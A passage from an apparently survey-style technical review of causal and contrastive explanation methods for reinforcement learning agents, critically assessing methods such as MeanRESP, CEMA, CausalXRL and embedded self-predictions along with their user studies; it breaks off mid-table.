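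*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) is the main later work on explanations that responds to the 2023 method. It credits Yu and colleagues with removing the need for an expert's graph, but it estimates the effects between variables instead of running independence tests and no longer ties arrows to actions. *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals* (Islam, Barua and colleagues, 2026) also uses causal chains and counterfactuals, for an agent that controls a wireless network, and reports minimal loss in the policy's performance.

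### A learned model without a learned graph

Some work described as causal explanation does no causal discovery. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a December 2025 survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, includes an experiment in which a neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. They rate the importance of a state variable by changing it slightly and measuring how much the predicted next state changes, averaged over many states. To answer a what-if question, they put a different action into the network and read its prediction.

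They tried this in CartPole and LunarLander. The network rated the angle of the pole as most important in CartPole, and the horizontal position as most important in LunarLander, which da Costa Cunha and colleagues consider physically sensible. They also measured how much the importance ratings varied between similar states, on the view that a good explanation should be stable:

| Environment | Variance, learned model | Variance, random attribution | Reduction | Correlation of predicted and actual next state |
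|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.003 | 0.076 | 96% | 0.9997 |
| LunarLander | 0.023 | 0.074 | 68% | 0.994 |

The average reduction of 82% is unimpressive because the baseline is random attribution, which assigns importance without looking at the environment. The survey also describes this baseline as giving every variable the same importance, but equal ratings would have a variance of zero. The reported values are close to 0.083, the variance expected from drawing each rating at random between 0 and 1. Almost any systematic method would be more stable than random ratings, including a useless one that always named the same variable. A comparison with another explanation method, such as attention weights or a surrogate tree, would have been more informative.

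The high correlations are also easier to achieve than they look. In both environments the state changes little from one step to the next, so a prediction of no change would probably correlate strongly with the truth too. Answering a what-if question requires predicting the small difference that an action makes, which the correlation hardly measures.

The importance ratings come from the model of the environment, not the policy, so they can't explain why an agent chose an action. The network also receives all variables as inputs, without a test for which are causes. This arrangement led Yu and colleagues' attention weights to indicate game time as a cause of supply depots.

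## Causal models of the decision procedure itself

In an action influence graph, actions are only labels on arrows, so nothing in the graph can count as the cause of an action. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) builds a causal model whose output is the action. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) simulates a scene many times to find what varies with the action. Neither method needs a person to draw a graph of the environment.

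### From a Markov decision process to a causal model

Nashed and colleagues use two causal models. One treats state variables as possible causes and keeps the policy fixed. The state variables determine the state, and the policy then determines the action.

The other model covers rewards, transition probabilities and the values of states. Its equations are those of value iteration, a standard way to compute a policy when the whole decision process is known:

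V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from state s. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The agent picks the action with the highest expected total. (The paper's equation for this last step leaves out the immediate reward, presumably by mistake.)

The arrows in this model run from later rewards back to the current action, because the planner computes a state's value from what can follow it. In an action influence graph, the arrows run from the action to the reward.

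Nashed and colleagues make the discount factor an external variable, so it can't be a cause. Their program therefore couldn't identify the low discount factor as the fault in the treasure-hunting agent described earlier unless someone made that variable internal.

### Changing one state variable

The paper's example is a robot on a grid. Its state consists of its horizontal and vertical position, the number of steps before it breaks down, and whether its location is normal, dangerous or suitable for repairs. It can go up, left or right, or repair itself.

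Suppose the robot is at (5, 2), a normal location, with four steps left, and goes up. The program changes the location type from "normal" to "repair", keeps everything else the same and runs the policy again, and the robot now repairs itself. The location type is therefore a cause of going up, and the program can output the explanation that the robot went up because it wasn't at a repair location.

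Changing one variable isn't enough when there is a backup cause. Imagine a StarCraft agent that attacks if it has more than 18 soldiers or if 14 minutes have passed, and suppose both are true. With ten soldiers it would still attack, because of the time. The program may therefore change other variables too, which form the witness set. A variable is a cause if it passes three checks:

1. The variable has the value in question, and the agent chooses the action.
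2. Some other value of the variable, combined with the changes to the witness set, leads to a different action.
3. If the variable keeps its actual value, the agent still chooses the action, whichever of the witness changes the program makes.

Setting the time to ten minutes doesn't stop the attack, but setting it to ten minutes and the army to ten soldiers does. The size of the army is therefore a cause. (Halpern's 2015 definition, which holds other variables only at their actual values, would make army size and time a cause only as a pair.)

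The responsibility of a cause is 1/(1 + the number of variables in the witness set). It is 1/2 for the army and would be 1 if no other variable had to change. An algorithm called MeanRESP combines this with the share of alternative values that change the action. It gave these scores for the robot:

| Position | Location type | Steps to breakdown | Action | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | Repair | 5 | Repair | Location type (0.64) |
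| (5, 2) | Normal | 4 | Up | Location type (0.50), position (0.26) |
| (4, 3) | Normal | 2 | Left | Steps to breakdown (0.85), position (0.68), location type (0.60) |

In the last row, the robot would break down on the direct route to a goal, and the time to breakdown gets the highest score. The scores don't quite match the published algorithm, so they are best read as a rough ranking. Location type has three possible values, so by that algorithm it should score 1/3 or 2/3 when changing it alone is enough.

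This procedure changes the agent's situation and runs the agent's own policy, which is the direct check that Madumal and colleagues didn't report. It also works for the agent that builds a supply depot whenever it has ten workers. It counts the number of workers as a cause because changing that number changes the action, whereas the distal method's filter would delete it from the explanation.

However, the model has no arrows between state variables, so the program can create impossible states. For example, it can put a robot at (5, 2) and also at a place for repairs, even though the map fixes (5, 2) as a normal location. A planner that computes an action for every combination of values still returns a definite action for such a state. A neural network was never trained on such states, so its output may be arbitrary. An environment graph would help by showing which variables depend on each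 other.

### Rewards as causes

At (5, 3), the robot has to choose between left and right. Going left takes it towards goal 1 with probability 0.4 and goal 2 with probability 0.6. Going right takes it towards goal 3 with probability 0.99 and goal 4 with probability 0.01. The four goals are worth 80, −50, −40 and 100. Ignoring the costs of moving, repairs and breakdowns, the two actions are worth:

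- left: 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × (−50) = 2
- right: 0.99 × (−40) + 0.01 × 100 = −38.6

The robot goes left. Nashed and colleagues let each reward vary between −100 and 100 and find that the rewards for goals 1 and 3 are causes of this choice. In the simplified sums, left would be worth −42 if goal 1 were worth −30, and right would be worth 10.9 if goal 3 were worth 10. Either change would make the robot go right. Goal 2 isn't a cause, because even at −100 it only lowers the value of left to −28. Goal 4 isn't one either, because its reward is already the highest allowed.

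The result depends on the range of rewards someone chooses to consider. If goal 2 could be worth −120, the value of going left could fall to −40 and the robot would then go right, so the reward for goal 2 would become a cause.

In another version, a repair earns 2 instead of costing 1. The robot still goes left, but now only the reward for goal 3 is a cause. The robot repairs itself over and over to collect the repair reward, so it never visits goal 1. A developer who saw that the reward for goal 1 no longer mattered could notice that the rewards were badly designed.

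These answers require access to the decision process that the agent plans with. A model-free agent has no rewards or transition probabilities to change, so testing a reward as a cause would mean retraining it with a different reward. The extended journal version, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025), points out that learned networks don't represent these quantities explicitly. MeanRESP can still test state variables on a network, because it only needs to run the policy on changed inputs.

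### The cost of an exact search

In the worst case, MeanRESP's running time is proportional to 2^(2n) times the number of states, where n is the number of state variables. For the robot, which has four variables and 972 states, this product is about 249,000. For nine StarCraft variables with ten values each, it would be 2.6 × 10^14. The search usually takes far less time because it can abandon a combination as soon as one check fails.

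Rewards and transitions are much harder. The robot's decision process has a transition probability for every combination of state, action and next state, about 3.8 million in total, and the worst-case time for the exact search more than doubles with each added variable. The exact method also requires a fixed planning horizon and variables with a limited number of values. Nashed and colleagues propose several ways around these limits:

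- **Shared rules:** If the robot slips equally often everywhere, the program can vary one slipping probability instead of thousands of transitions. This can keep the result exact.
- **Small witness sets:** Limiting the number of other variables that may change saves time but misses causes with low responsibility.
- **Sampling:** The program tries a random selection of alternative values, which also allows continuous variables.
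- **A shorter horizon:** The program ignores states more than a set number of steps away and removes arrows that form loops.
- **Beam search:** To find which future states matter most, the program keeps only the few most influential ones at each step.

### What 189 people preferred

Nashed and colleagues recruited 189 people in the United States and Canada through Prolific. Each person watched three short clips of a simulated car on a highway and ranked seven explanations of what it did. Four came from the causal method, one each for state variables, rewards, transitions and future values. The other three came from older methods by Elizalde and colleagues (state variables), Khan and colleagues (rewards) and Wang and colleagues (transitions). All seven used the same sentence template.

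People preferred the explanations in this order, with p-values below 0.0001:

1. causal explanations from state variables and from future values (tied)
2. Elizalde and colleagues' explanations from state variables
3. causal explanations from rewards and from transitions (tied)
4. Khan and colleagues' explanations from rewards
5. Wang and colleagues' explanations from transitions

Participants preferred the causal version in each of the three direct comparisons. But they preferred the older method based on state variables to the causal explanations based on rewards and transitions, so the kind of information in an explanation seems to matter at least as much as the method of selecting it. Preferences didn't vary noticeably with age, gender or how often people drove.

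In one published example, the older method's explanation for a move to the right was only that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in the left lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. It is clearly better, but participants may have preferred it because it was more detailed. The statistical test treats the rankings as independent, although each person ranked all seven explanations. Participants made no predictions, and the study didn't include action influence graphs. The journal version reports two user studies and again a strong preference for the causal explanations.

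### Rolling back a traffic scene

Changing a single state variable is less informative in traffic, where a driver's decision depends on what several other vehicles are about to do. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that a structural causal model of such a scene could become too large and might need frequent recomputation. Their method, CEMA, needs only a simulator that can continue the scene from an earlier moment. To explain an action of a self-driving car, the program proceeds as follows:

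1. It rolls the scene back to a time before the action.
2. It simulates 100 futures from there. It samples destinations and paths for the other vehicles and lets the car's own planner drive.
3. It records whether the car took the action in each future, what rewards it earned and how the other vehicles behaved.
4. It ranks the rewards and the vehicles' behaviour by how strongly they go with the action.

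The ranking follows a psychological theory by Quillien and Lucas (2023), in which people imagine alternatives close to what happened and pick as causes the facts that vary most closely with the outcome.

In one scenario, the self-driving car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down to turn right. To find the car's goal, the program subtracts the average rewards in futures without the lane change from those in futures with it. The largest difference is in the time to the destination, so the answer to "why will you change lanes?" is that the car will reach its destination sooner.

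To estimate how other vehicles influence the car's decision, the program turns their behaviour into yes-or-no features, such as whether vehicle 1 slows down. It then fits a logistic regression, which predicts whether the car changes lanes from a weighted sum of the features. If vehicle 1 slows down in 50 of the 100 futures, and the car changes lanes in 45 of those but in only five of the others, slowing down gets a large weight. The program fits separate regressions for the time before the action and the time from its start onwards. If the passenger asks why changing lanes is faster, the answer is that vehicle 1 will decelerate and turn right, which will make it slower than the car.

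The program can also answer "why aren't you going straight?" by comparing the futures in which the car takes each action. It can also describe what the car would do if another vehicle behaved differently. In a scenario where a stopped vehicle lets the car merge, the program answers "what if vehicle 3 went straight?" by explaining that the car would slow down and give way.

### Correlation across simulations

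Because the program samples the other vehicles' behaviour at random, a correlation between that behaviour and the self-driving car's later action is better evidence of a cause than it would be in ordinary recordings. This doesn't hold for every feature the program measures, such as whether another vehicle is slower than the self-driving car. That becomes true if the car changes lanes and speeds up, even when the other vehicle's speed stays the same, so the feature could be partly a result of the lane change it is supposed to explain.

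The comparison of rewards has a similar weakness. Gyevnar and colleagues base it on randomised trials, but the planner doesn't choose its actions at random. Suppose the car changes lanes only when vehicle 1 is slow. The trip then takes 25 seconds, but would have taken 30 if the car had stayed behind. When vehicle 1 is fast, the car goes straight and takes 20 seconds. Judging by the averages, 25 and 20, changing lanes seems to add five seconds to the trip, when it saves five. As in the earlier medical example, the averages are misleading because the two groups faced different conditions.

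For this comparison, Gyevnar and colleagues roll the scene back only to just before the action, which limits how much the traffic can differ. Their published answers are sensible. Simulating both actions in the same traffic would remove the problem.

### Tests in four driving scenarios

The program's answers agreed with expert explanations of the planner's behaviour in four scenarios. Gyevnar and colleagues then added irrelevant vehicles, up to 20 in total in one scenario. This produced 180 features, more than the number of simulated futures, yet the most important causes stayed the same.

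The rankings were also stable with between five and 100 simulations, and when the predictions about other drivers became almost random. The second result suggests that the rankings are robust to errors in those predictions, but it doesn't cover other errors in the simulator, such as a wrong model of how the car itself plans.

To compare CEMA's explanations with human ones, the researchers asked 54 people to watch animations of driving scenes and explain the self-driving car's behaviour. They selected 25 of the best explanations for each of the four scenarios and mixed them with five from CEMA. Another 200 people then rated random selections from 1 to 5. Human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average than CEMA's, which was not significant (p = 0.21). The difference was 0.22 points and significant when participants didn't know which explanations came from the car. CEMA therefore did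 at least as well as selected explanations by non-experts. But the non-experts had to guess the car's reasons from a video, so a high rating shows that an explanation is plausible but not necessarily true.

Half of the 200 people answered questions about trust in self-driving cars before they saw the explanations and half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group (p < 0.05). The largest difference was in whether people found the cars' decisions predictable (3.33 compared with 3.10), though nobody was asked to predict what the car would do. Since everyone in the second group had read both human and CEMA explanations, the difference in trust can't be credited to CEMA alone. People who rated CEMA's explanations more highly also trusted the cars more, but they may have liked the explanations because they already trusted such cars.

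CEMA needs a simulator instead of an environment graph, and the simulator must include the agent's policy and a model of how other agents behave. For the StarCraft agent, this would mean a copy of the game and a model of the opponent. People also choose the features, and a cause without a feature can't appear in an explanation. If another vehicle's turn signal made the car change lanes, CEMA's explanation could include only that the vehicle slowed down and turned, because none of the features records signals.

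## CausalXRL: causal graphs over strategic features

CausalXRL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, explains play in strategy games, where a player commands a whole army at once. CEMA, by contrast, explains the actions of only one vehicle among many in traffic. The arrows in CausalXRL's graph link features such as the number of barracks and the number of enemy soldiers, and the graph contains no actions. A program learns the arrows from recorded games.

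### Why the arrows have no action labels

The main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game played on a 16 by 16 grid. Bases produce workers, and barracks produce Light, Heavy and Ranged soldiers. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) turned the game into a test environment for reinforcement learning in which the agent must control all its units at the same time.

In a single step, a worker may harvest, a barracks may start training a new soldier and two soldiers may attack. If an enemy Heavy then dies, several of these orders and the enemy's own moves may have contributed. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that it makes no sense to assign each arrow to one action. The formal definition of an action influence model allows a separate equation for each set of actions. But ten units that can each follow six kinds of order give about 60 million sets, and nearly all of them would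 be missing from the data.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that action labels tell people little, because each type of unit has fixed abilities and anyone watching can see that attacking units destroy the enemy's base. This argument is less convincing, since a newcomer may not know the rules. Most participants in Madumal and colleagues' study were not regular players, and explanations made of such rules helped them predict what the agent would do.

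Dropping the labels also makes actions harder to explain. A user who wants to know why the agent built a barracks has to ask about the number of barracks instead. The graph cannot represent an order that changes no feature, such as a retreat.

### From recorded games to arrows

People first choose the features, which in MicroRTS are counts of each type of unit on each side. In the procedure Zhang and colleagues describe, experts watch replays and propose features independently, argue about their disagreements while looking at the same replay, and then vote, with each vote weighted by the expert's confidence. If two experts with confidence 0.9 and 0.6 accept a feature and a third with confidence 0.5 rejects it, the score is (0.9 + 0.6)/(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.75. Zhang and colleagues report no results from the procedure, such as how often experts disagreed.

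The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It replays games of the trained agent and stores the features each time they change.
2. It calculates how much each feature changes from one stored state to the next.
3. For each ordered pair of features, it fits a regression that predicts the next change in the second feature from the current value of the first and of the remaining features.
4. It uses the regression to predict this change twice, with a higher and a lower value of the first feature and everything else the same. The difference is the estimated effect.
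5. It draws an arrow if the central 95% of the estimated effects are all above or all below zero.

The regression adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. One tree might add 0.3 to the predicted number of new Ranged units if the agent has a barracks, and another might subtract 0.1 if it has few workers. The fitting method is Bayesian, so it produces many plausible versions of the sum, each with its own estimate of how one feature affects another. The program draws an arrow from the first feature to the second if the central 95% of these estimates excludes zero. For example, it would draw an arrow from barracks to Ranged if that range were 0.1 to 0.6, but not from barracks to workers if it were −0.2 to 0.1.

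Madumal and colleagues' equations could only estimate a typical total. Predicting changes avoids this problem because a new barracks is a change of 1.

The rule for drawing arrows can produce false ones, although Zhang and colleagues call it conservative. The version of MicroRTS they use for computational tests has 14 features and therefore 182 ordered pairs. If no feature affected any other and each interval excluded zero 5% of the time, the program would draw about nine arrows. The rule can also miss a real effect that is positive in some states and negative in others. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping similar estimates and drawing an arrow if any group lies consistently on one side of zero.

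### The global graph and the local model

The global graph summarises all the recorded games and shows which features affect which, but not how strongly. A local model applies the same regressions to a single state and labels each arrow with the average estimated effect. The arrows can therefore differ between states, whereas in Yu and colleagues' model an action always activates the same ones.

In the paper's example of a local model, one of the agent's workers is building a barracks, while the enemy already has one and is producing a Heavy. The model has these arrows, among others:

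- The agent's barracks increase its Ranged.
- The agent's Ranged reduce the enemy's Heavies.
- The agent's Heavies reduce the enemy's Heavies.
- The agent's Ranged and its own Heavies reduce each other.

In the graph, more barracks lead to more Ranged, which lead to fewer enemy Heavies. Zhang and colleagues call this a promising strategy because the arrow from Ranged (−0.88) is stronger than the one from Heavies (−0.55).

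It is unclear which two arrows have these weights. If both point to the enemy's Heavies, the weights compare two ways of fighting them, and Ranged work better. But the sentence with the numbers comes directly after the one about Ranged and Heavies reducing each other. If the weights belong to that pair of arrows, they show only that Ranged reduce the agent's Heavies more than the other way around. They would then describe what the agent tends to build, not which soldier is better against the enemy.

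The unit of the weights is also uncertain. The program standardises the counts, so −0.88 may be the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in Ranged rather than of one more soldier.

In the game, a Ranged from the new barracks did kill an enemy Heavy. Zhang and colleagues also tested the other route by making the agent produce more Heavies, and one of these killed an enemy Heavy too. Intervening in the game is the right kind of test, but each result is a single event, and soldiers kill enemy soldiers in most matches. A stronger test would continue the game from the same state many times, with and without an extra Ranged, and compare the number of enemy Heavies.

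### Arrows that form a loop

One participant in the expert study, E5, was confused by the two arrows between the agent's Ranged and Heavies, which seemed contradictory. The experimenter had to explain that they represent a trade-off. Both soldiers cost two resources and come from the same barracks, so producing more of one leaves less for the other.

The loop is valid because each arrow runs from a current count to a later change in another count, and the drawing uses one node per count for both moments. *Case Studies of Causal Discovery from IT Monitoring Time Series* (2023) notes that such a summary graph can contain cycles. Using separate nodes for each moment would remove the loop but make the graph larger. The summary graph also doesn't specify when an effect occurs, as *Large Causal Models for Temporal Causal Discovery* (2026) explains.

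Loops make it harder to give numerical answers to what-if questions. In slides about the method, Zhang and colleagues ask how the number of enemy Heavies would change if the agent had more barracks. More barracks lead to more Ranged units, which limit the number of the agent's own Heavies, and having fewer Heavies allows still more Ranged units. The total effect depends on how many steps one follows, and the paper gives no rule for combining the weights.

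The evidence for this loop is also fairly weak. When Zhang and colleagues required the central 99% of estimates to lie on one side of zero, both arrows disappeared from the global graph.

Even the usual 95% rule removes arrows that must exist given how the game works. Only bases produce workers and only barracks produce Heavies, but going from 90% to 95% deletes the arrow from the agent's bases to its workers and the one from the enemy's barracks to its Heavies. This is probably because these counts vary too little in the recordings. Low variation also explained the missing arrow from workers to money in Yu and colleagues' graph.

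### What the regressions leave out

Zhang and colleagues assume that their features include every relevant state variable. This is hard to believe for MicroRTS, because counts of units leave out each unit's position, health, carried resources and current action, all of which the full state in Huang and colleagues' environment includes.

Suppose the agent builds Ranged mainly after its workers have cut the enemy off from resources, so the enemy can no longer build Heavies. The regression would then estimate that Ranged reduce enemy Heavies, even if the Ranged never attacked. Adding the enemy's resources as a feature would solve this particular problem. Zhang and colleagues added one such variable, elapsed time, which they use to fit the regressions but omit from the drawings of local models.

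The agent's habits can create the same kind of error. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes an agent that must collect a key near the start of a corridor and then open a door at the end. The agent always has the key when it reaches the door, so its location alone seems to determine the reward. If someone places the agent next to the door without a key, predicting the reward from location fails. Recordings of a well-trained agent contain many regularities of this kind, and keeping only a few features makes these regularities harder to tell from causes.

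Each regression also omits the current value of the feature whose change it predicts. For example, the published algorithm predicts the next change in enemy Heavies from all the other features, but not from the current number of enemy Heavies. Suppose each enemy Heavy has a 10% chance of dying per step, whatever the agent builds, and that states without Ranged units contain one enemy Heavy on average, while states with three Ranged units contain five. The expected losses per step are then 0.1 and 0.5 Heavies, and the regression will attribute the difference to the Ranged units unless another feature indicates the number of Heavies.

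Storing a state only when the features change can also distort effects, if a tick of the clock doesn't count as a change. For example, suppose the agent gains a worker every 100 steps and a barracks adds a soldier every 100 steps. Every stored change is a new worker when there is no barracks, but only half are when there is one. The barracks then seems to halve worker production, although the agent gains workers as fast as before.

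Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017) show in *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* that regressions which favour simple functions can badly misjudge an effect even when the data include every common cause. They warn especially about cases where the treatment depends on the expected outcome, as when physicians treat the patients they expect to do worst. Similarly, an agent may build Ranged because it expects Heavies. Hahn and colleagues recommend adding the estimated probability of treatment as an input to the regression. Zhang and colleagues mention a model of how treatments come about, but their published algorithm doesn't use one.

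### A model of behaviour

Some arrows reflect the agent's policy. The graph will have an arrow from barracks to Ranged if the agent uses its barracks for Ranged, or to Lights if it uses them for Lights. Two agents in the same game can therefore get different graphs, which was impossible with a hand-drawn action influence graph.

But the arrows combine the rules of the game with how the agent and its opponent play. The opponent was CoacAI, which won the 2020 MicroRTS competition. An arrow from enemy workers to enemy barracks, for example, reflects how CoacAI plays. The same agent might get a different graph against another opponent.

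Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour in the recorded games, not meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning or its network's computations. This is a sensible limit on what the method can show. In the paper's lay summary, however, they go further and promise "the reasons behind specific decisions". The restriction to recorded games also matters for what-if questions, because these often concern situations the agent avoids.

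### Predicting actions and measuring speed

To test whether the local models match the agent's behaviour, Zhang and colleagues add the action to the graph as another variable. For each feature with an arrow to the action, they fit a regression that predicts the action and weight each prediction by the strength of that feature's arrow. PongDuel in the table is a two-agent version of Pong.

| Environment | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
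|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL did worse than the decision tree in CartPole and better in the other three environments. The largest gain was 5.7 percentage points, in MicroRTS-Lite. That gain was only 3.7 points on the F1-score, which accounts for both missed actions and false alarms.

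The gains may have little to do with causes, because each regression also receives features that have no arrow to the action, and a sum of many trees usually predicts better than a single tree. Giving the same kind of regression all the features without a graph would have shown whether the graph helps. The test also leaves out states in which the local model has no arrow to the action. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many there are, so the scores don't show how often the method can account for an action.

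The CausalXRL paper doesn't compare its method with action influence models, arguing that the two explain different things and that arrows in the MicroRTS graph don't correspond to single actions. This is a fair reason not to compare the graphs in that game. But the agents in CartPole and LunarLander take one action at a time, and Madumal and colleagues had already published prediction scores for both. CausalXRL scores higher than their best equations, but its scores come from different agents and a filtered set of states, so they don't show which method is better.

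CausalXRL appears much faster than PC and FCI, two standard causal discovery algorithms that use conditional independence tests. It built the global graph for MicroRTS-Lite in 0.5 seconds, compared with 20.9 seconds for PC and 7.4 seconds for FCI. In CartPole, the times were 0.1, 1.7 and 0.8 seconds. If the 0.5 seconds included fitting all 182 regressions, each would have taken less than 3 milliseconds. That is very fast for this kind of model, so the time may cover only the calculation of effects from regressions fitted earlier.

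It is also odd that FCI was faster than PC, because FCI begins much like PC and then needs additional tests, according to *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023). The difference may come from the software. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) explains that FCI does the extra work because it allows for hidden common causes, while PC assumes there are none. CausalXRL also assumes there are none, so it avoids part of the problem that FCI is designed to solve.

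Zhang and colleagues object that the number of independence tests can grow very quickly with the number of features. This is true of algorithms that test each pair of variables many times, holding different sets of other variables fixed. Yu and colleagues' rule tests each pair only once, so the number of tests grows no faster than the number of regressions in CausalXRL. Zhang and colleagues don't time that rule. They also don't check any of the learned graphs against a known correct one, which Yu and colleagues did.

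### The study with eight experts

Zhang and colleagues recruited eight experienced strategy game players through a mailing list for graduate students. Each had played for more than seven years, and their average playing time was over 1,000 hours. They watched a match, wrote down the causes and effects they noticed, and compared their list with the global graph. They then answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps after a given state, both with and without a local model. All eight answers were correct with the local model, compared with four out of eight without it.

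The two conditions also differed in other ways. Participants without the local model could look back at earlier states and see SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs, while participants with the local model couldn't look back. Losing the earlier states should have made the questions harder, which counts in CausalXRL's favour, but the SHAP values may have distracted the participants who had them.

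The published questions also suit the graph. One is about how the agent will respond to enemy Heavies, and most of its options have the form "build a barracks, then build more Ranged", which participants could match to a path in the graph. Another is about which type of unit would be affected first if the enemy had more Heavies. Participants can try to answer this by following the arrows from the enemy's Heavies, so a correct answer may show only that they can read the graph.

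The result could also be due to chance. If each person answered one question in each condition, four people did better with the local model and nobody did worse. If the model were useless, all four would still do better in the same condition one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory and suggestive, and say the study was too small for statistical comparisons.

Participants rated the local models from 4.38 to 4.63 out of 5 on being understandable, satisfying and sufficient. The global graph scored lower, with 3.75 for sufficiency, and E5 wanted it to show whether each effect was positive or negative. Participants did not rate the SHAP values for comparison. The highest trust rating, 4.75, was for the statement that the explanations were consistent with the agents' strategies. Participants could compare the explanations with what happened in the game, but they had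 no independent information about why the agent acted as it did.

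## Learned contrastive models: embedded self-predictions

A program can also answer "why A rather than B?" without a causal graph. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) trains an agent that predicts several named consequences of each action, such as damage to an enemy base, and computes the action's value from these predictions. To explain a choice, the program compares the predictions for the two actions. The agent uses these same predictions to choose its actions, whereas CausalXRL and the original action influence model are separate from the agent's policy.

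### Simulating both courses of action

Lin and colleagues were not the first to explain actions by their expected consequences. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, simulate what would happen if the agent did what the user has in mind. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. A user asks why it moves up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. The program answers in four steps:

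1. It adds a bonus to the agent's action values for the actions the user named. The bonus fades with distance from the current state.
2. It simulates the agent's usual policy and the altered one for a fixed number of steps, always taking the most likely next state.
3. It translates both paths into concepts such as "next to the monster", which separately trained classifiers recognise.
4. It reports the consequences that appear on only one of the paths.

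The bonus doesn't force the agent to follow the user's route exactly, so the altered policy can still take a worthwhile detour. But the method needs a model of the environment, and the most likely path can leave out a serious risk. If each step beside a trap has a 10% chance of ending in a fall, the most likely path never includes one, although an agent that takes ten such steps falls in about 65% of the time. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*.

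In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations and mostly preferred those that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed pointless.

Lin and colleagues object that simulated consequences have no connection to how the agent computes its preferences.

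### Splitting the reward into parts

In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, took the explanation from the agent's own values. Their agent learns a separate action value for each type of reward and picks the action with the highest sum. Here is an example with invented numbers for an agent in a racing game:

| Action | Progress | Crashing | Total |
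|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Go straight | 6 | −8 | −2 |
| Difference | −1 | 7 | 6 |

The agent swerves because this makes a crash much less likely, although it loses a little progress.

These explanations can mislead if the program trains each part separately. Juozapaitis and colleagues show this in a grid world with gold and treasure, where an agent trained this way stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. The program estimated the gold value as if the agent would fetch the gold after hitting the wall, and the treasure value as if it would fetch the treasure instead. Walking into the wall therefore had a higher estimated value than taking the treasure, which would have ended the episode.

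They avoid the error by training every part on the same next action, the one with the highest total. They prove that, for agents that store their values in a table, each part then converges to the correct value under the best policy.

In LunarLander, the parts showed that the agent's choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which are small bonuses and penalties that designers add to guide learning. The penalty for crashing hardly mattered, even close to the ground. This wasn't obvious from watching the agent, which landed safely. The researchers also noticed that another agent predicted positive totals for rewards that could only be negative, and traced this error to the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights.

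However, splitting the reward works only if the reward has several meaningful parts, so it doesn't work in a game where the agent gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing.

### Predicting things other than reward

A general value function removes this restriction. It predicts how much of any chosen feature will accumulate if the agent follows a given policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives examples of features as simple as whether a loud bang just occurred. If the feature is the reward, the general value function is the ordinary action value.

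The program learns these predictions much as Q-learning learns action values:

Q_F(s, a) ← Q_F(s, a) + α(F(s, a) + γQ_F(s′, a\*) − Q_F(s, a))

F(s, a) is the amount of the feature in the current step, and a\* is the action the agent prefers in the new state s′. Suppose the feature is damage to the enemy's base and the current prediction is 8. The agent does 2 damage in this step, and the prediction for the next state is 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, so the prediction rises from 8 to 9.5.

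a\* is the action with the highest action value, which is not necessarily the action that causes the most damage. If the rule used the most damaging action instead, it would predict the future of an agent that cared only about damage. The same error made the agent in the grid world walk into a wall.

### Computing the action's value from the predictions

An agent could learn such predictions alongside its policy and never use them. Lin and colleagues' embedded self-prediction model makes the agent use them by computing the action value from the predictions:

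Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

Q_F(s, a) is a list of predictions, one for each feature. The combining function C is a neural network that turns this list into a single number, and the agent picks the action with the highest number. "Self-prediction" means that the agent predicts the results of its own policy.

The combining function receives only the predictions, so the agent must value two actions equally if their predictions are identical. Every preference therefore comes from a difference in at least one prediction. The predictions are part of the agent's decision, whereas a surrogate tree can match an agent's choices without reflecting how the agent made them.

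The prediction network learns from the features, using the rule above. The combining network learns from the reward, as in deep Q-learning (DQN), the neural network version of Q-learning. Errors in the action value change only the combining network. If they also changed the prediction network, its output for "damage" could drift towards whatever number helped to predict reward and stop measuring damage.

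The policy and the predictions depend on each other. To keep learning stable, the program calculates its targets with older copies of both networks, which it updates at intervals or gradually.

### Dividing the difference among the features

If the combining function is linear, it multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose an agent prefers action A to action B, and the program finds these differences:

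| Feature | Weight | Prediction for A minus prediction for B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy buildings destroyed | 3 | 2 | 6 |
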